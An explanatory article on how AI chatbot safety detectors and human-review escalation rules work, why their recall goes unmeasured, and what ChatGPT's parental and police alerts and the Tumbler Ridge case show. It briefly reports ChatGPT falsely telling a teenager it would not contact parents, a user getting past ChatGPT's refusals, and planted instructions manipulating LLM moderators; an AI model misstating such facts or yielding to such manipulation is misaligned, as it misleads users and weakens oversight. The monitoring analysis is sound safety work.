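# Deterministic AI Guardrails and the Unmeasured Recall of Their Detectors

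## What an escalation rule promises and what it depends on

Companies that run chatbots, social networks and similar services cannot have people read everything that passes through them, so they use software to flag items that look dangerous and have people review those. The software, called a detector, may be a classifier (a model trained to sort items into categories), a large language model following written instructions, or a keyword search. An escalation rule is a fixed instruction to send every flagged item to a person or block it. Engineers call such a rule deterministic because the same input always leads to the same result, whereas a language model may judge the same text differently on two occasions.

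A typical escalation rule is that a person reads every flagged conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a similar rule. The company flags accounts and conversations using classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. Trained staff then assess each flagged account or conversation in context. They can ban the user, dismiss the case as low risk, or pass it on for a deeper investigation that may lead to a police referral.

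Under the rule, a person reads every conversation the detector flags. The rule doesn't specify how many dangerous conversations the detector can miss, how long flagged ones can wait, or how often the reader must judge them correctly. OpenAI's statement gives no figures for any of these. A company could follow the rule exactly with a detector that flagged nothing. Nobody would run such a service on purpose, but companies have an incentive to flag fewer conversations because the rule then costs less to follow.

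OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes the same route to human review for users who plan to harm others, and the description starts with the words "when we detect". OpenAI also admits that ChatGPT had let through some content that it should have blocked, usually because the classifier "underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". The admission concerns automatic blocking, but human review depends on the same kind of judgement.

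### Rules about facts and rules about judgements

Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a code recipe from a maker of workflow software, shows how a deterministic layer works and why engineers want one. The recipe moderates text that users submit. A language model first gives the text one of three verdicts: safe, review or block. A few short functions then search it for banned keywords, phone numbers and email addresses. If any of them finds a match, the program sets the verdict to "block", whatever the model returned, and stores the model's reasoning inside the new verdict. A hard rule can therefore make a verdict stricter but never more lenient. In the recipe's example, a user praises a product and adds an email address "for a special deal", and the hard rule blocks the message even though the model rated it safe.

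Temporal's stated reason is that a language model can invent things and that a user can manipulate it by planting instructions in the text it reads. Planted instructions can't persuade a search for an email address to ignore a match. Two users who post the same phone number get the same treatment. Because the model's reasoning is stored, someone can check months later what it concluded and which rule overrode it. When the rule sends items to people instead of blocking them, reviewers have no discretion to skip a flagged item, even on a busy shift. If they skip one anyway, the breach is easy to find because the records show a flagged item with no review. These advantages explain why such rules are common in systems where a mistake has serious consequences.

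An escalation rule's reach depends on the condition that triggers it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work on running AI programs that write software, reserves deterministic rules for exact violations, where the program wrote to a directory outside the allowed ones, attempted a forbidden operation, or left out a required approval token. A computer can check these conditions directly, just as it can check whether a payment exceeds a set amount or a file's hash is on a list. The rule "every payment over $10,000 goes to a person" therefore catches every such payment that passes through the system. "Every conversation in which someone plans violence goes to a person" can't work the same way, because no field in the data records whether someone is planning violence. A detector has to classify the conversation first, and the rule acts on that classification.

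People can easily mistake a keyword rule for a check on the harm it is meant to prevent. A rule can check whether a message contains an email address in the usual form, but deciding whether the writer is trying to lure a buyer off the platform takes judgement, and the address is only a sign of that. A seller who spells the address out in words does the same harm, and a simple pattern would probably let the message pass. The rule can therefore catch every address in the usual form and still miss other attempts to lure buyers away.

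Two systems give an idea of how much deterministic detectors miss. In *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for chatbots that support family caregivers, fixed text patterns have a recall of 60–70%, meaning they find that share of the violations they target. Violations in subtler wording, such as medical advice phrased as a polite question, go to a language model. *CyberLLM* (2026) looks for security flaws in automotive software. Its deterministic rules found 34% of the flaws in a test set, and adding a language model raised this to about 70%. Neither version raised false alarms on harmless code, so the false-alarm rate alone could not have revealed how many flaws the rules missed.

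### One day's conversations

An example makes the usual vocabulary for detectors easier to learn. Suppose a chatbot service carries 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them are harmful. A detector flags 1,000 conversations, of which 60 are harmful, and people read all 1,000.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless | 940 | 9,998,960 | 9,999,900 |
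| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

*Prevalence* is the share of all items that are harmful (1 in 100,000). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful (60 out of 1,000, or 6%). *Recall*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of harmful items that the detector flags (60 out of 100, or 60%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that the detector flags (940 out of 9,999,900, or roughly 1 in 10,600). The service has kept its rule perfectly, but nobody will ever read the day's 40 *misses*, the harmful conversations that the detector did not flag.

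Because the event is rare, 94% of the conversations the reviewers read are harmless, even though the detector wrongly flags fewer than one harmless conversation in 10,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that, for rare events, false alarms can outnumber correct flags even at a false-positive rate that looks low. Rarity also makes overall accuracy misleading. The detector in the example gives the right answer for 99.990% of conversations, but one that never flagged anything would score 99.999%. For this reason, Shang, Langlois and colleagues (2023), in *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data*, judge the classifiers that sort Yahoo's email by precision and recall rather than accuracy.

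Most detectors produce a score, and their owners choose the *threshold*, the score above which an item is flagged. *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an escalation rule in daily use at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. A model scores each item from 0 to 1 for low quality. Items below the threshold pass automatically, and the rest go to a person. Lowering a threshold raises recall but lengthens the reviewers' queue. In the example, a lower threshold might flag 10,000 conversations and catch 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Recall would rise to 80%, precision would fall to 0.8%, and the staff would have ten times as much to read.

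Recall therefore depends partly on staffing. *HateDay* (2024) used a representative day of Twitter posts to estimate how much hate speech people would catch if they reviewed only what the best public detectors of the time had flagged. Reviewing 1% of the day's tweets would catch 20–40% of the hate speech in most languages and countries. Catching more than 80% would require reviewing at least 10% of all tweets. Newer detectors may do better for the same effort, but someone still has to decide how much review to pay for, and a promise to review everything flagged doesn't specify that amount.

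The 60% in the example comes from knowing all 100 harmful conversations, which no real service does. Real figures for recall come from samples, so they need a *confidence interval*, the range of values that the sample leaves plausible at a stated level, usually 95%. For a simple random sample Shang and colleagues use the standard approximation:

recall ± 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / n)

The count *n* includes only the harmful items in the sample, no matter how many harmless ones people also had to label. If the detector flagged 60 of 100 harmful items, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If it flagged 6 of 10, the interval runs from about 30% to 90%.

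Harmful items are rare in a random sample. Shang and colleagues describe a mock test of 5,000 emails in which a classifier finds 138 of the 246 that belong to its target category. Recall is 56.1%, plus or minus 6.2 points, which is a wider margin than the 5 points the business wanted, even though the category makes up nearly 5% of the mail. At the prevalence in the chatbot example, 5,000 random conversations would contain an average of 0.05 harmful ones.

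A perfect score on a few cases is easy to misread. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of them work. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found 6 that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The audit's screening tool, a language model, had flagged all 6, so its recall was 100%. The approximate formula would give a margin of error of zero, which is far too small for six cases. The audit reports an exact interval of 54% to 100%, so the data are compatible with a tool that misses nearly half of such conversations.

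### Why precision is known and recall is not

By the end of the day in the example, the reviewers have read the 1,000 flagged conversations and labelled each as harmful or harmless, which is enough to calculate precision. Calculating recall also requires the number of harmful conversations the detector missed. In the example there are 40, about 1 in every 250,000 of the 9,999,000 conversations that nobody opened. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged conversations each day would take 250 days, on average, to find one.

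Reviewing flags more carefully does not help measure recall. Suppose that the detector had missed 4,000 harmful conversations instead of 40. Recall would be 1.5% instead of 60%, but the review log would be identical, with 1,000 flags, 1,000 readings and 60 confirmed harms. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, states that measuring recall in content moderation requires finding violations among the items that the platform left up.

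The gap also affects the next version of the detector. At Pinterest, reviewers label escalated items by default, but they label items that passed mainly when an audit samples them. Gao and colleagues warn that retraining a model on whatever labels are available can amplify its blind spots, since most of the labels come from items the model had already flagged. They recommend recording how each label was obtained and giving more weight to the audited items, because each represents many others that nobody checked. Lawyers sample the documents they discard for a similar purpose. Both methods require paying people to read material that is nearly all harmless.

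*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines what happens when researchers use a language model to label their data, in this case job postings that offer remote work. According to the study, validations usually report precision. Reading a sample of the postings labelled "remote" would have shown that the label was almost always right, but it would not have revealed the remote jobs the model missed. Those misses were not random. The model caught postings that announced remote work at the top of a short text and missed those that mentioned it once in a long one, and the long postings tended to be for better-paid jobs. Caught items are a poor guide to missed ones because whatever made an item easy to catch is likely to be absent from the misses.

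The audit of Ash found similar misses. One user had explained a private code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and colours for how close the user was to acting. Later messages that used only the code did not trigger the chatbot's safety classifier, since they contained nothing explicit. Among 20,000 conversations, clinicians confirmed 80 that involved suicide risk or self-harm and that the classifier had not flagged. Stamatis and colleagues found these because a second detector, their screening tool, had selected them for review. The count excludes anything both detectors missed, so 80 is a minimum. The 600 randomly chosen conversations were a small check for such cases.

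On a public network, user complaints reveal some of the harmful posts that detectors miss. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that moderators of the social network Bluesky usually see only the posts that users report or the system surfaces, so other harmful posts can go unlabelled. A post is reported only if someone who sees it minds enough to act. Complaints are less useful for finding misses in private chatbot conversations, because often nobody else is present, and a person who wants help planning an attack has no reason to complain about receiving it.

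Agarwal and colleagues work out how much such reports can establish. To estimate recall from them, one would need the reported misses to resemble the unreported ones, and there is no reason why they should. Each confirmed report is nevertheless one definite miss. The number of confirmed reports therefore sets a minimum for the misses and a maximum for recall:

recall ≤ correct catches / (correct catches + confirmed reports)

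If users reported 5 of the 40 missed conversations in the example, the ceiling would be 60/65, or 92%, while true recall is 60%. If they reported none, the ceiling would be 100%, which rules nothing out. The ceiling can still refute a claim. In one of the paper's invented illustrations, a platform has made a million removals and confirmed 140,000 reports of things it missed, so its recall is at most 87.7% and it cannot have met a target of 95%. The count has to include every correct removal by every route, or the ceiling comes out too low. A high ceiling does not show that recall is high, because a platform with few confirmed reports may have a good detector, users who have given up reporting, or staff who reject most reports.

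### From a flag to a catch

A flag is worth something only if a person reads the item while there is still time to act and sees it for what it is. The detector, for its part, can flag only the items that reach it. The share of all harmful items that a human sees in time and recognises, the end-to-end catch rate, is therefore a product:

end-to-end catch rate = coverage × recall × share reviewed in time × share the reviewer recognises

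*Coverage* is the share of harmful items that the detector checks. Suppose a detector checks 95% of a service's harmful conversations and flags 60% of those (its recall), and reviewers read 90% of the flagged ones in time and recognise 85% of those as harmful. The service catches 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.44 of its harmful conversations, so it misses more than half, even though every factor except recall is at least 85%.

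Each factor is conditional on the one before it. The 85% applies only to the harmful conversations that reviewers read in time, which are a selected group. Multiplying factors defined this way gives an exact result without assuming that the steps fail independently. But the result can be wrong if the factors come from separate tests. If a detector sends reviewers mostly blatant cases, testing the reviewers on subtle ones will underestimate how well they do on the cases they receive. If a recall figure already counts unscanned conversations as misses, multiplying it by coverage counts those misses twice.

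Coverage can be zero for a whole category of harm. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes a period when OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The quality of the existing detectors made no difference for those harms. Partial coverage is harder to notice. The Pinterest model misses an estimated 13% of low-quality items, but it receives only the doubtful cases that simpler models upstream could not settle, so the 13% excludes any items those models wrongly approved.

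Reviewers run short of time when too many messages are flagged. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages.

Recognition is the easiest step to take for granted because it comes after the alarm. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested it in computer security, using a language model to decide which alerts a human analyst should see. The detectors had raised alerts on 39 of 73 attacks, a recall of 0.53. The model closed about 90% of the false alarms, as intended, but it also closed between a third and a half of the alerts that pointed to a real attack. This removed 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue and lowered recall to between 0.30 and 0.37. People may do better or worse than this model,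 but the experiment shows how much an escalation chain can lose after a correct flag.

Detectors and reviewers working in sequence lose an item if any step fails, whereas safeguards working in parallel lose it only if all of them fail. Ash's two parallel safeguards are its safety classifier and the chatbot itself, which its makers trained to offer crisis resources. The chatbot offered these resources in 77 of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. Stamatis and colleagues still caution that every layer has some error rate and that failures can compound. Offering a hotline number is also not the same as having a person read the conversation.

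The escalation rule governs only one factor in the product, the share of flagged conversations reviewed, and requiring review of every flagged conversation does not ensure that it happens in time. If people at the service in the example read all flagged conversations promptly, the catch rate would rise from 44% to 48%. Raising recall from 60% to 90% instead, with everything else unchanged, would bring it to 65%. With recall still at 60%, even prompt readers who never made a mistake would bring the catch rate to only 57%, because coverage and recall limit which conversations reach them.

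The product also stops at recognition and does not cover what the company does next. British Columbia's lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting concerns that next step. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI had flagged the ChatGPT conversations linked to the attack and did not warn the police.

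## ChatGPT's alerts to parents and police

OpenAI may alert a parent if a teenager seems to be in crisis in a private ChatGPT conversation, and it may alert the police if a user seems about to hurt someone else. Both kinds of alert start with a detector and go through human reviewers. Two events in 2026 gave outsiders some evidence of how well this process works. The Tumbler Ridge shooting led OpenAI to explain why it had not called the police about a user its software had flagged. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by an American nonprofit that rates technology for families, reports what happened when testers posed as teenagers in crisis.

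### How a conversation reaches a parent or the police

Parental alerts work only if a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that the teenager might be thinking about self-harm, and a small, specially trained team reviews the situation when it finds any. If the team sees signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they have opted out. OpenAI tells them only what they need to protect the child and does not show them the conversation. The announcement says that no system is perfect, but the only error it describes for these alerts is a false alarm.

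OpenAI's reviewers can ban users who threaten other people and refer their cases to the police. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might tell the police about an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. At that time it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. By April 2026 OpenAI said it used structured criteria for the most serious cases and had help from mental-health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. It also stated more firmly that it notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

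Many teenagers are not covered by the alerts to parents. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced protections that switch on for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17, or whom the company's software estimates to be under 18. Teenagers without a linked parent get these protections but not the alerts. Teenagers who register as adults get the protections only if the software estimates that they are under 18. Common Sense Media's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework and giving their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved into the teen mode. A longer trial might have had a different result, since the estimate also draws on how old an account is and when its owner uses it.

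On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how many families had linked their accounts, how long alerts took to arrive, and how often the system failed to send an alert when it should have. The number of linked families and the rate of missed alerts would provide much of what is needed to estimate coverage and recall. After the testing, Common Sense Media reported that OpenAI had published no safety data on individual features that would let a parent or school check its claims.

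### The invented teenagers

The testing ran from 13 July to 17 August 2026, before the teen mode launched, and from 25 August to 28 September, after the launch. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each period, on mental health and many other subjects, including homework and friendship. They posed as 13-year-olds with a linked parent and as 17-year-olds without one, and in the second period they added more ages and some free accounts. Only the linked accounts could produce a parental alert, so all the evidence on alerts comes from them.

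One experiment looked for the point at which an alert goes out. Testers opened more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history and linked each to a parent's account before starting to talk. They played four characters:

- a 14-year-old with an abusive father, who asks for a plan to end her life;
- a 13-year-old with a history of self-harm, who asks how to injure herself more seriously and then disguises the question as schoolwork or cooking;
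- a 17-year-old who has been in residential treatment for an eating disorder and wants support for eating less before a competition;
- a 16-year-old who purges up to twice a day and hides it from her family.

Some conversations lasted under 5 minutes, and others lasted 15, 30 or 45 minutes. Two of the characters had conversations that lasted an hour. All the conversations contained explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges. No parent account received an alert.

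The other evidence comes from testers who worked through a long list of mental-health prompts over several weeks. After the launch, they sent 450 prompts from one linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided beforehand that 251 of these called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number or a referral to a professional. The parent account received two alerts, one about suicide or self-harm and one about disordered eating, each within an hour of the testing on that topic. Before the launch, testers had sent 990 prompts from a similar account, 541 of them at crisis level. Those prompts also produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message.

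Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history and not on how serious a message is. The results fit that explanation, but the two groups of accounts differed in other ways too. The accounts that produced alerts were paid, had been linked for weeks, and had sent hundreds of messages, so they had many more chances to set off an alert. The accounts that produced none were free and new. The assessment also suggests that a teenager who has used ChatGPT for months of homework before first mentioning a crisis may be no better protected than the new accounts were. The test did not include that case, which is the one parents would most want to know about. Testers could check it by giving an account a few months of ordinary homework questions before the first disclosure.

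After seeing a draft, OpenAI responded about the new accounts, telling Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. It later added this to a help page. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it uses the time to check the adult's identity, because linking a child to the wrong parent, or to someone dangerous, would be worse than a delay. Once the link exists, the company has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour. It also objected that much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched.

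The objection about timing is partly valid. Alerts for eating disorders did not start until 10 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI announced them, so earlier conversations on that subject could not have triggered one. Alerts for self-harm, however, had existed for almost a year. On the linking delay, Common Sense Media checked its records and found that some of the accounts that produced no alert had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation but does not say how many accounts were in each group. If 13 accounts had been linked long enough and none produced an alert, the exact 95% confidence interval for the alert rate would run from zero to 25%. With only 5 such accounts, it would run from zero to 52%. Even a result from that few accounts would be hard to reconcile with a system that catches most conversations like these. The delay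 is also a gap in coverage, because a parent who links accounts during a crisis gets no alerts for the first few hours.

### What a planted test can measure

The testers who invented the teenagers were running a *planted test*, in which someone sends a made-up harmful item through a live system to see whether the system flags it. Because testers write the harmful items themselves, they don't have to search real conversations for misses. A planted item also tests every step between the message and the parent's inbox, including steps that a laboratory test of the detector would leave out. This is how the testers found the three-hour linking delay.

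But an outsider who receives no alert can't tell which step failed. The detector may have missed the conversation, or a reviewer may have read it and decided it didn't show acute distress. The reviewer may also have recognised a test, since an account describing psychosis, mania, an eating disorder and attention problems within a few weeks would look odd to a trained reader. OpenAI could plant the same conversations itself and record the step at which each one stopped.

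The alert rate in Tech Times UK's headline, two alerts across 450 prompts (0.4%), is not a measure of recall. The psychiatrists had judged that 199 of the prompts did not call for a crisis resource, so sending no alert was probably right for those. Dividing by the other 251 gives 0.8%, which is not recall either, because a message can call for a hotline number without showing the acute distress that OpenAI requires for an alert. The prompts also covered more than a dozen conditions, most of which the alerts were never meant to cover, and few parents would want a separate email for every message in a single crisis. Counted by topic, the system scored two out of two, since the account raised suicide and self-harm, and then disordered eating, and the parent was notified about both.

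For a parent, the natural unit is probably the account, because a parent most needs at least one warning to arrive in time. Counting accounts makes the sample very small. Both of the heavily used accounts produced alerts, which gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 16% to 100% for the alert rate. If two of four such accounts had produced alerts, the interval would be about 7% to 93%. Narrowing the margin to 10 points either way would take roughly 100 accounts, each with its own linked parent and a believable history. OpenAI could easily do this, though it would be a lot of work for a nonprofit.

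The same prompts were much better for measuring a different safeguard, the advice ChatGPT itself gives in the conversation. Each prompt should get its own response, so the prompt is the right unit, and testers scored every reply. Of the 201 different prompts that called for a crisis resource, ChatGPT offered one for 77% before the launch and 74% after it. As a recall figure, 74% has a margin of error of about six points. Testers could also measure false alarms. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource for 27 of the 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, none of which called for one.

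The result also varied with the subject. For suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT offered some resource 88% of the time in both windows and none 12% of the time. OpenAI's own figure from a year earlier was similar. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reports that, according to the company, its tools failed to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. The assessment's overall rate is below 88% partly because it includes subjects such as mania and psychosis.

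### Whether testers write like teenagers

Recall on planted conversations equals recall on real ones only if the two are alike in the ways that affect the detector. The testers tried to make theirs realistic, with misspellings, missing capitals and abrupt changes of mood, and they gave each character a family history and instructions for how her disclosures should deepen. But the characters state their problems plainly within a few exchanges and keep returning to them, while real teenagers may hint, joke, or mention a crisis once in the middle of a question about chemistry. A user of the chatbot Ash who wrote about self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours was harder to detect than any of these characters. If most teenagers are less direct than the characters, a detector will have lower recall on them than it did in the test.

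Other differences have the opposite effect. OpenAI says some risks become clear only from a pattern across one long conversation or several, and real accounts contain months of conversations. A detector that relies on this history would do worse on an account created that afternoon. The 13-year-old character's attempts to pass off a question about cutting as one about cooking also resemble a tester probing for a weakness, and a detector or reviewer might treat them that way.

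These biases make the test more useful for showing failure than success. Flagging every explicit conversation would not have shown that the detector could catch a teenager who only hints. Its failure to flag explicit ones is harder to excuse, at least for accounts past the linking delay. When Common Sense Media's testers disclosed the same kind of content to AI mental-health apps designed for teenagers, a parent received a phone call within 15 minutes. This comparison doesn't depend on how typical the messages were. Those apps serve far fewer people than ChatGPT and exist for this purpose, as the assessment partly acknowledges, but the result shows that software can recognise such messages quickly.

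### Tumbler Ridge, step by step

There has been no comparable public test of the alerts to police. The best evidence about them comes from the shooting at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School in British Columbia on 10 February 2026. Sixteen days later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence.

In June 2025, about eight months before the attack, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account belonging to the attacker. Human reviewers found that the user had violated the company's usage policies, and OpenAI banned the account. The company did not contact the police because the reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", which was the threshold for a referral at the time.

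The chain worked as a system for enforcing OpenAI's usage policies. The detector flagged the account, a person reviewed the flag, and the company acted on it. An escalation rule requiring human review of every flagged account would therefore have changed nothing.

The attacker also had a second account. OpenAI's separate system for recognising banned users who return did not connect the two accounts. The company found the second one only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police. A miss discovered through a catastrophe is a poor basis for estimating how often such misses happen, because banned users who return and never make the news leave no similar trace. O'Leary does not say whether the violence detector had flagged anything in the second account, so it is unclear whether that detector also missed something.

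Later reporting suggests that the detector had many chances to flag the attacker's account. *The Red Flags OpenAI Ignored Before a Mass School Shooting* (The Wall Street Journal, 2026) reports that the attacker planned violence, or imagined or role-played mass shootings, in dozens of chats, and pushed past ChatGPT's refusals. An account with many such chats is much easier to catch than an account with only one. If each chat were an independent trial, a detector that flagged only 10% of them would have a 96% chance of flagging at least one of thirty. Chats are rarely independent, because a user whose phrasing escapes the detector once will probably escape it again. Still, OpenAI's success in catching this account is weak evidence of how its software would handle someone who discusses an attack only once.

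Lawsuits dispute what happened after the flag. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (McQue, 2026) describes court filings that also refer to internal warnings that did not lead to a call to the police. According to the letter, reviewers looked at the account and judged that it fell short of the threshold. If the lawsuits are right, some employees recognised the danger and others decided not to act. Better criteria or training might fix a mistaken judgment by reviewers, but would do little about a decision not to act on a recognised danger. Neither version suggests that a detector failed to flag the first account.

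### How a new definition changes recall

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before reviewers can find a risk of imminent violence. O'Leary writes that under the new criteria the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered it today.

The new criteria therefore improve the detector's record without any change to the detector, because they count the same flag as correct and the reviewers' dismissal of it as a mistake. Under the old criteria, the flag was a false alarm as far as the police were concerned, and the reviewers were right to stop it.

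Over many cases, changing the definition can change recall a lot. Suppose a detector flags 1,000 accounts in a month, and people later learn the truth about every user.

| Who counts as a case for the police | Cases | Flagged cases | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only users who reveal a target, means and timing | 20 | 18 | 90% | 1.8% |
| Also users who show less explicit signs of imminent violence | 100 | 50 | 50% | 5% |

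The detector flags the same 1,000 accounts in both rows. Recall falls from 90% to 50% because the 80 newly included users write less explicitly and the detector flags only 32 of them. Precision rises because those 32 flags used to count as false alarms and now count as correct. If the detector had flagged 78 of the 80, recall would have risen to 96%. A company that quotes a recall figure therefore needs to state what it counted as harmful, and a figure measured under old criteria may no longer apply once the criteria change.

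O'Leary also promises that OpenAI will periodically reassess the thresholds of its detectors for violence. This matters more now that the criteria have changed, since a threshold that suited explicit plans may be too high for vaguer signs. O'Leary doesn't mention an easier check, which is to apply the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI has already banned. Reviewers have already read those accounts, so rereading them would need no new detector. OpenAI began revising its criteria several months before the letter, so it may have had looser ones before the attack, while the June 2025 account was closed but had not been referred to police.

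### The reviewers' queue

Every extra flag takes up a reviewer's time. Pulitzer Center describes OpenAI's review team as overstretched, and the volume of material helps explain why. ABC7 Bay Area reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. If reviewers spent five minutes on each person, they would need 100,000 hours a week, the work of 2,500 full-time staff. OpenAI doesn't promise to review them all, and most are presumably adults whose parents it would never contact. Even so, a small team could keep up only if the detector left out most of these cases.

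Even a small shortage of reviewers soon causes long delays. Suppose that 1,000 flagged conversations arrive each day and reviewers can read 900. After a month, 3,000 conversations are waiting, and a new one will wait more than three days. Reviewers will eventually read every conversation, but a parent may hear about a crisis after it is over.

Under these conditions, a more sensitive detector can reduce the share of harmful conversations that reviewers read promptly. Suppose reviewers read 900 of each day's 1,000 flags in time and recall is 60%, so a harmful conversation has a 54% chance of being read promptly. If OpenAI lowered the threshold, recall might rise to 75% while the flags doubled to 2,000. If the same team still read 900 of them, in no particular order, the chance would fall to 34%. Reading the most serious cases first would avoid much of the loss, and OpenAI does let reviewers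 give low-risk flags a lower priority. But software can only order the flags by its own severity ratings, which OpenAI has admitted are sometimes too low, and the conversations it underrates would wait longest.

Common Sense Media's results give some evidence about delay, but not about its cause. Before the launch, one alert took three hours and another took three days. They may have waited in a queue. Or the detector may have missed the first serious message and responded to a later one, in which case the reviewers could have been quick. After the launch, both alerts arrived within an hour, which is an improvement, though two cases are too few to establish a typical time. Neither alert included the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't tell whether the child had written the worrying words minutes or days earlier. Common Sense Media recommends that OpenAI include this time and publish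 how long alerts normally take.

### The case for narrow criteria

OpenAI cites privacy as its reason for being cautious about alerting outsiders, and the size of its service supports part of the argument. ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users. If OpenAI wrongly reported one in a million each week, police would receive reports on 800 innocent people a week, or more than 40,000 a year. Some of them would be novelists or people venting about an employer. The Tumbler Ridge attacker's role-played shootings may have looked much like the violent stories that other people write with ChatGPT for fun. A visit from armed officers can endanger someone in a mental-health crisis. Users who expect the company to report them may also stop confiding in the chatbot, and then it can't suggest a hotline.

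Alerting a parent can also do harm. The 14-year-old in the test lives with an abusive father and writes that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The test counts the missing alert as a failure, but a careful reviewer might have withheld it. OpenAI's descriptions of the alerts don't cover what reviewers do when the parent is the danger. Anyone measuring the recall of parental alerts has to decide whether alerting that father would count as a success.

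Respecting teenagers' privacy also requires telling them the truth about who may learn what they disclose. Common Sense Media's testers had turned on parental notifications for a linked account registered to a 16-year-old, but in one conversation ChatGPT stated that it would not contact the user's parents. A teenager who believed this might disclose something without realizing that their parents could be alerted, and a parent who relied on the alerts might wrongly assume that their child was safe because none had arrived.

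Narrow criteria can also leave real threats unreported, and Tumbler Ridge is the clearest example. The old threshold worked only if people planning violence revealed enough of the plan to a chatbot, an assumption OpenAI has since abandoned. Privacy is a good reason to limit whom the company tells and how much it tells them, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. OpenAI could publish how many accounts its detectors flag, how quickly people review them and how many cases it refers, without identifying anyone.

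Measuring a detector's misses raises a harder privacy problem, because someone usually has to read private conversations that it did not flag, nearly all of them innocent. Testers can avoid most of that intrusion by planting conversations they wrote themselves and checking whether the detector flags them.

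## How lawyers estimate recall from the documents they discard

Lawyers in American lawsuits measure misses more directly, by reading a random sample of the documents their software discarded. A party to a lawsuit must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests. In a large case it may hold millions of emails, contracts and chat messages, far too many to read, so software sorts them. In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents, and a classifier learns from the labels how to score the rest. Some newer tools instead use a language model that follows written instructions. Documents with low scores usually go unread.

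Federal rules require a search that is reasonable and proportionate to what is at stake, not a perfect one. The other side has a motive to suspect that the discarded documents contain something damaging, and can ask a court to order more searching. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) lists a series of recent disputes over how the searching party should prove its review was good enough. Three of the article's five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. Chatbot users can rarely demand that kind of proof.

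### What the lawyers in 1985 had missed

*An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) provides the best-known evidence that searchers overestimate their own recall. It studied STAIRS, an IBM system that found documents containing any chosen combination of words. The system held nearly 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit. The two main defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, which two paralegals turned into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for changes until they stated in writing that they believed they had more than 75% of the relevant documents, the minimum they had said beforehand that they needed to defend the case.

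Blair and Maron measured recall only after that. The lawyers had already rated every document they received, and precision averaged 79%. Finding the relevant documents that the searches had missed was harder. For most requests, less than 2% of the database was relevant, so a random sample of the whole database would have had to be impractically large. Blair and Maron instead drew random samples from parts of the unretrieved material that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. The lawyers rated these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their search results.

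Across the 40 requests that Blair and Maron scored, recall averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. These figures are maximums, because the researchers didn't count relevant documents in the parts of the database they didn't sample. They thought they might have found less than half of the relevant documents that the searches missed. If they found half, a request with a measured recall of 20% had a true recall of about 11%.

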